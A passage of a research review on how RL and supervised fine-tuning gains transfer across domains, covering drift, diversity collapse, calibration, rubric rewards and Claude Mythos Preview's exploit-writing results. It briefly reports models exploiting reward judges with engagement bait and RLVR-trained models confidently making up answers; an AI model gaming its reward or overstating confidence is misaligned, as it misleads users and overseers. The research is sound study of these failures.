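They measured transfer with the Transferability Index described earlier, expressed as a percentage and averaged over the benchmarks in each group. An index of 50 means the group's relative gain was half that of mathematics, and a negative index means the model got worse.

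Huan and colleagues conclude that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains to other domains. The failures were mainly on non-reasoning tasks. Of the 15 models with indices listed in the July 2025 version of the paper, 14 improved on other reasoning tasks, but 10 got worse on non-reasoning tasks.

All nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) got worse on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning (RL) improved. But the models also had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so they could lose some of that ability. All six RL models started from base models, which are bad at following instructions and have room to improve.

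The controlled runs remove that difference. Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For RL, a program rewarded the model when its final answer was correct. For SFT, the model imitated solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that reached correct answers. One SFT copy imitated solutions with long reasoning before the answer, and another imitated shorter solutions. The scores below are from the July 2025 version.

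| Average score | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(These are averages of the individual scores. The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, which doesn't match the four scores it averages.)

RL on mathematics raised scores in all three groups of benchmarks, while both SFT copies lost much of their non-reasoning performance. The size of the transfer is much less certain because one benchmark, ACPBench, dominates the result for other reasoning. The base model scored 10.7 on it, lower than guessing would normally give on multiple-choice questions, and all three trained copies scored between 65 and 70. The base model probably failed to answer in the required form, which each kind of training fixed.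 The index for other reasoning, calculated from the published scores, is about 84 for the RL copy and about 86 for the SFT copy with long reasoning (the paper gives 79.6 and 68.6). Without ACPBench, the calculated values fall to about 15 and about zero.

Some of the losses also seem to come from how the model presents its answers. On HaluEval, the SFT copy with long reasoning fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Guessing would score far higher than 2.3 at telling true statements from invented ones, so it is more likely that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the model's output than that the model had lost nearly all its knowledge. Failing to answer the question is still a real loss for users, but it should be easier to repair than lost knowledge.

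### How the conclusion changed

The July 2025 version concluded that gains from RL transfer to other domains and that SFT causes forgetting. But the RL copy learned from rewards for answers it had written itself, while the SFT copies learned by imitating another model's answers. Either the training signal or the source of the answers could have caused the losses.

The later version reports further experiments and attributes the result to whether the model wrote the answers it was trained on. According to Huan and colleagues, training on the model's own answers (on-policy training) transfers better even when the model learns by imitation. A developer can do this by having the model attempt each problem several times and then fine-tuning it on its correct attempts. The abstract on the website of ICLR 2026, an earlier conference, already gave this conclusion.

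On the revised account, spillover requires training on the model's own answers, which developers can do with simpler methods than the RL required on the original account.

Other researchers dispute how much SFT must harm performance in other domains, even when the training answers come from another model. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that performance in other domains first falls during training, then recovers and improves if training continues, so a researcher who stops early would see only the fall. Huan and colleagues ran SFT for one and a half passes through the data, which could be too short, but confirming that would take a longer run. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also reports that the result depends on data quality and the base model's ability.

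The loss of general ability also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller rate greatly reduces the loss. In the controlled runs of Huan and colleagues, the learning rate for SFT was 50 times that for RL. Rates for the two methods aren't directly comparable, but it's unclear how much of the damage would remain if the SFT rate were lower.

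### Drift and forgetting

On-policy training probably does less harm because it changes the model less. Researchers measure the change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. If the trained model gives them probabilities q and the base model gives them probabilities p, then

KL = Σ q × log(q / p)

SFT on mathematics also changed how the model responded to ordinary instructions. On mathematics problems, Huan and colleagues measured a divergence from the base model of 0.084 for the RL copy and 0.372 for the SFT copy with short reasoning. On IFEval, which is unrelated to mathematics, the divergence was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT. For scale, if the base model is evenly split between two next words, the divergence is 0.08 when the trained model chooses one of them 70% of the time and 0.37 when it chooses that word 90% of the time.

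In one example from the paper, the model had to write an email resigning from a job. The RL copy chose a different word than the base model would have in 14 places, and an SFT copy did so in 158. The SFT copy added many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but out of place in a resignation.

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that drift of this kind predicts forgetting. Researchers can measure the drift on the new task alone, without knowing which old abilities to check. Lambert reports that the drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across several kinds of SFT and RL.

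*RL's Razor* then tested two features of RL that could keep drift small. RL trains on the model's own answers, and it usually also pushes the model away from wrong ones. The study compared four methods on science questions. GRPO, a common form of RL, has both features, and ordinary SFT has neither. 1–0 Reinforce, a simpler RL method, has only the first, and SimPO, which takes its examples from a fixed set, has only the second. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce reached the same performance on the new task with much less drift than SFT and SimPO. So training on the model's own answers is what keeps drift small, which agrees with the revised conclusion of Huan and colleagues.

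To see why, suppose there are two good ways to solve a type of problem, and the model uses one in 10% of its attempts and the other almost never. If it trains on its own attempts, nearly all the correct ones use the familiar method, so training strengthens an existing habit. If the developer instead supplies solutions from a model that prefers the unfamiliar method, training has to build a new habit, which is more likely to disturb the model's other habits.

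*Retaining by Doing* (2025) tries to explain why RL can cause less forgetting than SFT. This is puzzling in theory because SFT makes a model cover every kind of answer in its examples, whereas RL lets it concentrate on a few that score well, which would seem likely to cause more forgetting. In simulations with simple bell-shaped distributions, RL does cause more forgetting if the model starts with only one kind of answer. If the model starts with several, which is more like a real language model, RL can move one kind towards the new task and leave the others where they were, so the model forgets less than with SFT.

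A model that seems to have forgotten an ability may still have it. The LessWrong post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* describes a test in which a student model learned from another model's outputs in one mode and kept a separate mode. Its performance fell only in the mode where it had learned to imitate. The original ability was still there, but the new habits blocked it in that mode. The post also considers the hypothesis that imitation forces the student into a style of reasoning it handles badly. For instance, Qwen models format mathematics in a particular way, and may do worse when they copy a model that doesn't.

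### Reinforcement learning between domains

Since RL on a model's own answers does relatively little damage, it is the best place to look for positive transfer. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of the four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

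In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method to train small models on one domain at a time, with 1,000 questions from each, and measured the effect on five others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) did something similar with mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The table shows some of their results alongside the controlled runs on mathematics, including the SFT copy with long reasoning for contrast.

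| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Change in score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Graduate science | RL | +15.1 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Programming | RL | +10.9 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Health-care exams | RL | +2.6 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Graduate science | SFT | +13.3 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Programming | SFT | −7.8 | Huan and colleagues |
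| Mathematics | Health-care exams | SFT | −2.8 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Simulation | RL | +5.0 | Yang and colleagues |
| Tables of data | Simulation | RL | +14.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| Logic puzzles | Mathematics | RL | Often positive | *Can One Domain Help Others?* |
| Logic puzzles | Programming | RL | Inconsistent | *Can One Domain Help Others?* |
| Programming | Other reasoning | RL | Positive for a chat-tuned model, possibly negative for a base model | *Can One Domain Help Others?* |

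(Simulation here means working out what a program does with a given input.)

RL and SFT on mathematics improved performance in graduate science by nearly the same amount. Their results differed mainly in domains where SFT lowered performance, such as programming. Much of RL's apparent advantage in transfer therefore comes from avoiding those losses. RL also produced some gains that SFT did not, such as a rise from 67.7 to 74.0 on common sense about time, where the scores of both SFT models fell.

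None of these rows has a neutral control, so gains of 5 or 10 points may come largely from what a model learns in any RL training. *When Domains Interact* found similar gains from all four domains, which suggests this. Differences between source domains are more informative. With the same amount of training, practice with tables improved simulation almost three times as much as practice with mathematics did.

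Mathematics was the weakest source of transfer among the six domains that Yang and colleagues studied. They looked for the reason in the training updates. Each update follows a gradient, a list of how much each parameter affects the model's errors on a task. After a small step of size η on domain A, the errors on domain B change as follows:

new error on B ≈ old error on B − η × (gradient for A · gradient for B)

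The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a model with just two parameters, suppose the gradients are (3, 1) for tables, (2, 2) for simulation and (−1, 2) for mathematics. The product for tables and simulation is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, so training on tables reduces errors in simulation. The product for tables and mathematics is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so the same training makes the model slightly worse at mathematics.

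In the real models, tables had positive products with simulation, science and logic. Mathematics and programming had weak and often negative products with every other domain, and their product with each other was the weakest. This is surprising if one thinks of them as closely related skills. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models were pretrained on so much of both that further training improved only those particular skills. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the pretraining.

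Yet training on mathematics still raised simulation by 5 points. Timing may reconcile these findings. All six domains scored high on this measure of shared direction early in training, and mathematics and programming dropped to the bottom only after about 50 steps. A single-domain run, with 1,000 questions seen twice in batches of 64, lasts only about 31 steps. Models may first learn what every domain needs, such as finishing with an answer in the right format, and only later learn what is specific to each.

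Yang and colleagues also trained on all six domains together. In every domain, this gave higher scores than training on any single domain, including the one being tested. The mixed runs seem to have used six times as many questions, so the comparison doesn't show that variety itself is better. The team then built a system that picks the next domain by how much the model is learning from it and how closely its gradient aligns with those of the other domains. On the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the average score across the six domains from 31.8 with random mixing to 33.9. The score without any RL was 17.8, so most of the gain came from training on the mixture rather than from how the domains were picked.

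The system used less mathematics and programming data in training than random mixing did, but scores in both still rose. On MATH500 the gain was 5.0 points for a Llama model from Meta and 0.5 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues interpret this as spillover from the other domains. The evidence is thin, since the Llama scores under random mixing varied by about 3 points from run to run, and Qwen's gain is within the noise.

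### What carries over

When training in one domain improves performance in another, it may be because the two share procedures. A puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth requires the solver to assume that someone is lying, follow the consequences, and backtrack if they lead to a contradiction. A mathematical proof by contradiction works the same way. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, the base model scored 68.4 on MATH500 after training on such puzzles.

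In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues looked for these procedures directly. They studied a seven-billion-parameter model post-trained only on constraint-satisfaction puzzles, in which the solver must find an arrangement that obeys a list of rules, and examined how that training transferred to mathematics. They divided the model's written reasoning into nine kinds of step, identified recurring sequences of steps, and tracked them through training. But a sequence that appears in both domains isn't necessarily the cause of the gain. To establish that, researchers would have to prevent the model from using it and see whether the gain disappears.

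Changes in word use during training fit the same account. In Huan and colleagues' mathematics training runs, RL mostly changed how the model used logical connectives such as "But" and "So", which are as useful in a scientific argument as in an algebra problem. SFT changed the use of these too, along with many words irrelevant to the task.

A simpler explanation is that a model that has learned to write out more steps before answering may do better on any problem that needs several steps, even if the steps themselves are no better. The two SFT copies allow a rough test, because they learned from the same larger model and differed mainly in whether its solutions included long reasoning. On graduate science, the copy with long reasoning scored 55.9 and the copy with short reasoning scored 48.7. On programming and the health-care exams, long reasoning gave no advantage. On common sense about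 time, the copy with long reasoning did much worse, scoring 38.2, while the copy with short reasoning scored 66.1, close to the base model. Reasoning at length seems to carry over to hard science questions but hurt performance when a question needs a quick judgement.

A third possibility is that training draws out abilities the model already had. The puzzle results are consistent with this. After puzzle training, the base model scored 68.4 on MATH500, almost the same as the developer's own chat-tuned version (69.0). The puzzles may have taught the model little mathematics, and mainly got it to use what it had learned in pretraining. In *Where and What to Reward?*, RL on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and programming almost as much as RL on mathematics did, which is hard to explain unless the model already had much of the ability.

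RL also depends on the model already having some ability in the domain. When Yang and colleagues tried to use Llama's base model, it produced no correct answers in several domains, so every advantage there was zero and the model had nothing to learn from. They had to switch to the instruction-tuned version.

These explanations can all be true of the same model. Training on puzzles may improve a model's checking, lengthen its answers and teach it the correct answer format, even as it loses some ability through drift, and the published scores show only the net effect. The evidence is strongest for drift, because *RL's Razor* changed one feature of the training at a time and measured the result. Drawing out existing ability probably accounts for the largest part of the gains in small base models, since very different training data have such similar effects. Shared procedures have the least direct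 support, but they are the most interesting possibility because they could keep producing gains after the easy ones run out.

### From small models to frontier models

Huan et al. and Yang et al. studied models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the controlled runs were short. The RL run on mathematics with Qwen3-14B-Base had 140 steps. Frontier developers start from much stronger models, train for far longer, and mix many domains.

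The sizes of the effects should therefore not be applied to other models, since they vary even between small models. The same RL recipe gave a Transferability Index for other reasoning of 10 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 88.5 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Part of the gap may come from the index itself, which rises sharply when the gain in mathematics is small, but no single figure from these studies could represent language models in general.

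There are two reasons to expect less spillover in frontier models. A base model that can't give its answer in the right form gains a lot from almost any training, but frontier developers fixed that problem long ago. And if Yang and colleagues are right that heavy pretraining on mathematics and programming makes further training in them less useful in other domains, the effect should be strongest in models whose developers have concentrated on these subjects.

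Other evidence suggests that larger models would do better. Hernandez and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining grows with the number of parameters, though their largest models were about a hundred times smaller than GPT-3. Larger models also seem to lose less when they train on narrow data, though their skills may not spread further. In the survey by Huan and colleagues, a model called S1.1 had an index of −166 on non-reasoning tasks with seven billion parameters and −37 with 32 billion. The larger OpenThinker2 model also lost less than the smaller one, but it gained less on other reasoning tasks, with an index of 16 compared with 25.

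The finding most likely to hold at the frontier is that training a model on its own answers preserves its other abilities. Several groups have reached it with different methods, and a plausible mechanism for it doesn't depend on the model being small. It doesn't establish whether a long RL run on mathematics gives a frontier model new skills in other fields, and the short runs on small models can't establish this either. A frontier developer could find out by training two copies of a model, one with the mathematics and one without, but this would require a second large training run.

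## Do gains on tasks with checkable answers reach tasks without them?

Most of the experiments described so far tested transfer between tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, programming and multiple-choice science. Much valuable work, such as writing a sensible business plan or a persuasive essay, has no answer that a program can check.

RLVR, the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, requires answers that can be checked. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, no rule can reliably score tasks such as writing. If another model does the scoring, the model in training may learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses instead of writing better. Developers could largely avoid this problem if gains from checkable tasks spread to open-ended ones by themselves.

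### Varying the prompts and the reward

RL for mathematics usually differs from RL for conversation in both the prompts and the reward, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Shangjian Yin and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, separated the effects of prompts and reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using the same RL algorithm and settings.

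The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly in science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. For mathematics and web questions, a verifier could compare the model's final answer with a reference answer. The alternative was a reward model, which scored the whole response without using a reference answer.

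Yin and colleagues measured conversational ability with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both, an AI judge compares the model's reply with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, because judges tend to favour long replies.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
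| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

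RLVR on mathematics made the model much better at conversation. Dividing its gain by the gain from training on chat gives the share of the direct gain that spilled over:

AlpacaEval: (29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3) = 25.6 / 56.9 ≈ 45%

Arena-Hard: (64.2 − 26.5) / (79.4 − 26.5) = 37.7 / 52.9 ≈ 71%

The share was larger in the other direction, from chat to mathematics. Training on chat raised MATH500 scores by 7.6 points, which is 93% of the 8.2-point gain from training on mathematics. On AIME, a harder competition, it raised scores by 4.0 points, or 61% of the 6.6-point gain from mathematics training. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, so direct training can't explain much of this. Better formatting can't explain much of it either, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%, and correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer was rare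 even before training (1.8%).

The same study also tried supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 mathematics solutions. It left AlpacaEval at 5.2 and Arena-Hard at 25.5, almost unchanged.

### Why chat helps mathematics more than mathematics helps chat

A verifier gives a clear solution and a confusing one the same reward if both end in the right number, so training on that reward can improve the rest of the reply only as a side effect. A reward model scores the whole reply, and since people usually prefer correct answers, its scores probably reflect some of the correctness that a verifier checks. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be why chat training helped mathematics so much.

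Changing the reward alone did little for conversation. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Keeping the reward model but switching to chat prompts added another 26.9. Replies to a travel question can differ in almost everything, but correct solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in ways a reader would care about, so there is little for the reward model to distinguish.

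More training on checkable tasks doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the small mathematics run. Training on mathematics also seems to improve conversation mostly early on. The mathematics run had reached 27.2 on AlpacaEval a third of the way through training and rose only to 29.9 by the end, while the chat run rose from 42.4 to 61.2. The share of the gain that spilled over therefore fell from 60% to 45%, and longer training would probably have reduced it further.

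Mathematics training can also undo some of the gain from chat training. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat and then on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, though its Arena-Hard score stayed at about 80.

### Spillover, or learning to answer at all?

Base models are bad at conversation partly because they often fail to end their replies. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's replies ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with only 3.2% after mathematics training. If the base model lost every comparison in which it hit the limit, its score of 26.5% means it won about 26.5 / 0.744 ≈ 36% of the others. Finishing every reply and winning at that rate throughout would have raised its score by about 9 points, a quarter of the 37.7-point gain. Base models have other faults in conversation, so learning to answer properly could explain more of the gain.

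Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger base model and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The second is a better test because Meta had already tuned it to follow instructions.

| Starting model | Test | Before | After mathematics with verifier | After chat with reward model | Share that spilled over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
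| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |

The spillover is much smaller with Llama. The comparison is imperfect because Llama comes from a different family and gained less from the mathematics training (3.2 points on MATH500, compared with 8.2 for the smaller Qwen model). But Llama's AlpacaEval score also rose less for each point gained on MATH500, by 0.8 points compared with 3.1 for Qwen. One would expect this if most of the apparent spillover in the base models came from learning to answer.

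*DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar result for a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters. After initial fine-tuning, a round of RL focused on reasoning raised the AIME 2024 score from 59.0 to 74.0. AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8, but Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The last training stage, which added general prompts and a reward model for helpfulness, raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of that gain may be specific to the tests, since DeepSeek built the reward model's training data using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

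Huan and colleagues' mathematics-only RL run also fits this pattern. It raised the score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, from a very low 10.0 to 28.2. On IFEval, where the base model already scored 69.2, the score rose only to 70.0.

The starting point also explains an apparent disagreement with Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), who conclude in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that reasoning learned through RLVR generalises poorly to open-ended tasks. One of the models they tested was SimpleRL-Zoo, which another team had trained from the base model Qwen2.5-7B using RL on mathematics. It scored 35.4 on AlpacaEval, below the 37.1 of Qwen's own chat version and far below the 54.0 that Bhaskar and colleagues reached by training the same base model on chat. That is a poor score for a chatbot, but it is 31 points higher than the base model's 4.5. To learn how much of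 this gain is spillover, researchers would need a control model trained only to give complete, well-formed replies.

The scores also depend on which AI model judges the answers. When Yin and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rescore three of the models, the ranking stayed the same but the scores fell sharply. On AlpacaEval, the mathematics model's score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 and the chat model's from 61.2 to 21.9. A judge may also give high scores to the same kinds of answers as the reward model used to train the chat model. That would exaggerate the direct gain and make the spillover look too small by comparison.

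All of these tests consist of single requests, and Yin and colleagues trained with replies of at most 3,072 tokens and no extended reasoning. Their results therefore provide little evidence about open-ended work that takes days, such as a research project. The patience and checking that a model learns from long mathematical problems might be more useful in that kind of work.

### Fewer distinct solutions

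RLVR may also make a model less varied. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Its average success rate with one attempt is 16%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it is almost certain to solve both. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and B in 1 in 10,000. Its average success rate with one attempt has risen to 45%, but its chance of solving B in 256 attempts has dropped to 2.5%.

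In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, discussed earlier, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Given tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved more problems than their trained versions. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. To check whether lucky guesses could explain this, the team read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without teaching new ones.

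Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this reading in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. In a typical run, the model tries each training problem eight times. If it succeeds once, its chance of success on each try is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 very close to 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model worse at other problems by concentrating it on the solutions it already produces most often. Pass@256 can therefore fall overall even if the model has gained new abilities.

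Researchers tracked the problems that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During ordinary RLVR, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Training for too long lowered pass@256, which fell from 75.2% to 70.6% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while the single-attempt score rose from 37.3% to 37.7%. RLVR did narrow the range of problems the model could solve in these experiments, but much of the narrowing seems to come from how researchers run RLVR, which they can change.

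*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports this view. It proposes a method that preserves the ability to solve problems the base model can occasionally solve, and most of the method's advantage comes from this preservation. Yin and colleagues found that the base model did not overtake the mathematics model overall with up to 32 attempts on three years of AIME problems. The mathematics model solved 38.9% and the base model 33.3%.

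Other stages of training reduce variety too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. The line trained to reason at length lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, so RLVR had little left to remove. The ordinary chat line lost most of its variety during preference training, and RLVR narrowed it further.

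These effects are harder to judge in open-ended work. In mathematics, a lost solution shows up as an unsolved problem, but in an essay a model might express the same ideas in fewer ways or produce fewer ideas, and only the second is a serious loss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the answers converge in meaning rather than in wording, but that the models still make logically distinct claims.

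### Confident guessing

If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. The model should then always guess. Now suppose a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining still earns 0. A model that is right with probability p expects p − c(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, it should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With c = 9, it needs to be more than 90% sure.

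Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how standard RL affects models' responses to mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. It could cut the rate at which models declined to answer such problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the models' tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

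Commercial models showed signs of the same problem. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1, according to figures repeated in the essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*. The essay attributes the increase to grading that rewards lucky guesses. That is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it because the models probably differed in more than the amount of RLVR.

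Controlled work on open models has since produced similar evidence. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that models with stronger RLVR training attempted far more factual questions instead of abstaining. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on competition mathematics for every model tested. The gap came mostly from overconfidence, which RLVR made worse.

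*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that RL improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning but left models overconfident. Its explanation is that RL can only reinforce answers the model already produces, so if the model is highly confident in nearly all its attempts, right or wrong, there are few cautious attempts to reward.

Several teams have tried to fix this by changing the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer (the case c = 1 above). *CalibraRL* (2026) combines a reward for abstaining with a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer has a Brier score of 0.81 if given with 90% confidence and 0.04 if given with 20%. *CalibraRL* improved calibration on factual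 questions, and removing either component lowered average precision.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty builds in one attitude to risk. A doctor and a quiz player would want different thresholds. The fixes also depend on knowing which answers are right and which questions have no right answer, and nobody can supply those labels for contested questions in ethics or strategy. Overconfidence on such questions could be a harmful spillover from RLVR, but the essay on philosophy and conceptual research identifies no measurement of it.

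### Making open-ended work scorable

Developers can also avoid relying on spillover by finding a way to score open-ended work. One way is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular request, and have an AI judge decide whether a reply meets each one. With k criteria, the reward is

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k

where each c is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights w add up to 1. For a diabetic's meal plan, the rubric might give 0.5 for limiting sugar, 0.3 for staying within a budget and 0.2 for including a shopping list. A plan that goes over budget but meets the other criteria scores 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, a match with the known answer.

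*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a method that uses material from the web to build a rubric for each question. The survey also reports that combining verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can help even in mathematics, by penalising faulty steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

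Other methods use a judge's overall preference as the reward. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a judge to critique two pieces of creative writing and choose between them, then uses its choices as the reward. Bhaskar and colleagues had models reason at length before replying to ordinary chat requests, and scored the replies with a reward model. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on three chat benchmarks from 10.1 to 44.0. With the same training but no reasoning, the average reached 35.8, so reasoning first helps with open-ended requests when the reward covers them. The team also reports better results than with checklist rewards, and human evaluators agreed with the AI judges that reasoning helped.

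Results depend heavily on the judge's quality. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a weaker reward model, its chat average fell from 35.4 to 14.8. A stronger one raised it to 39.0, but the score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 61.7 to 47.7. Models can also learn to exploit the judge. In their experiments, models that reasoned before answering sometimes used engagement bait. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because using them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward.

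These methods train the model directly on writing, by collecting writing requests and rewarding good writing, so the resulting gains are not spillover. The chat run by Yin and colleagues likewise trained the model directly on chat, so only its effects on mathematics and programming count as spillover. The programming result is less clear because a quarter of the run's prompts concerned technology and computing.

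Direct training of this kind may not require a separate project for each field. A rubric has to suit each request, but a single reward model can score requests in dozens of fields. Gains could also spill over between open-ended fields, for example from legal memos to history essays. Yin and colleagues couldn't measure this because their chat prompts covered many subjects at once. To test it, researchers would have to keep history out of both the prompts and the reward model's training data, then see whether the history essays improved anyway.

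## Were the largest recent leaps spillovers or the result of targeted training?

Most controlled experiments on spillover used small models and short training runs. For the strongest models, outsiders have to infer spillover from published scores, and the most disputed case is a leap in computer security. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at breaking into software that the company at first released it only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for these skills, and attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, this is one of the largest spillovers so far.

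### The size of the leap

To attack software, an attacker finds a flaw, called a vulnerability, and then writes an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Anthropic asked its models to write exploits for vulnerabilities that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser and that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and 29 partial successes when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

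Anthropic also ran its models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at the third, but never took complete control of a program, the most serious outcome. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two mildest levels and took complete control of ten programs.

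The same contrast appears in tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22, an increase of 38%. But Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

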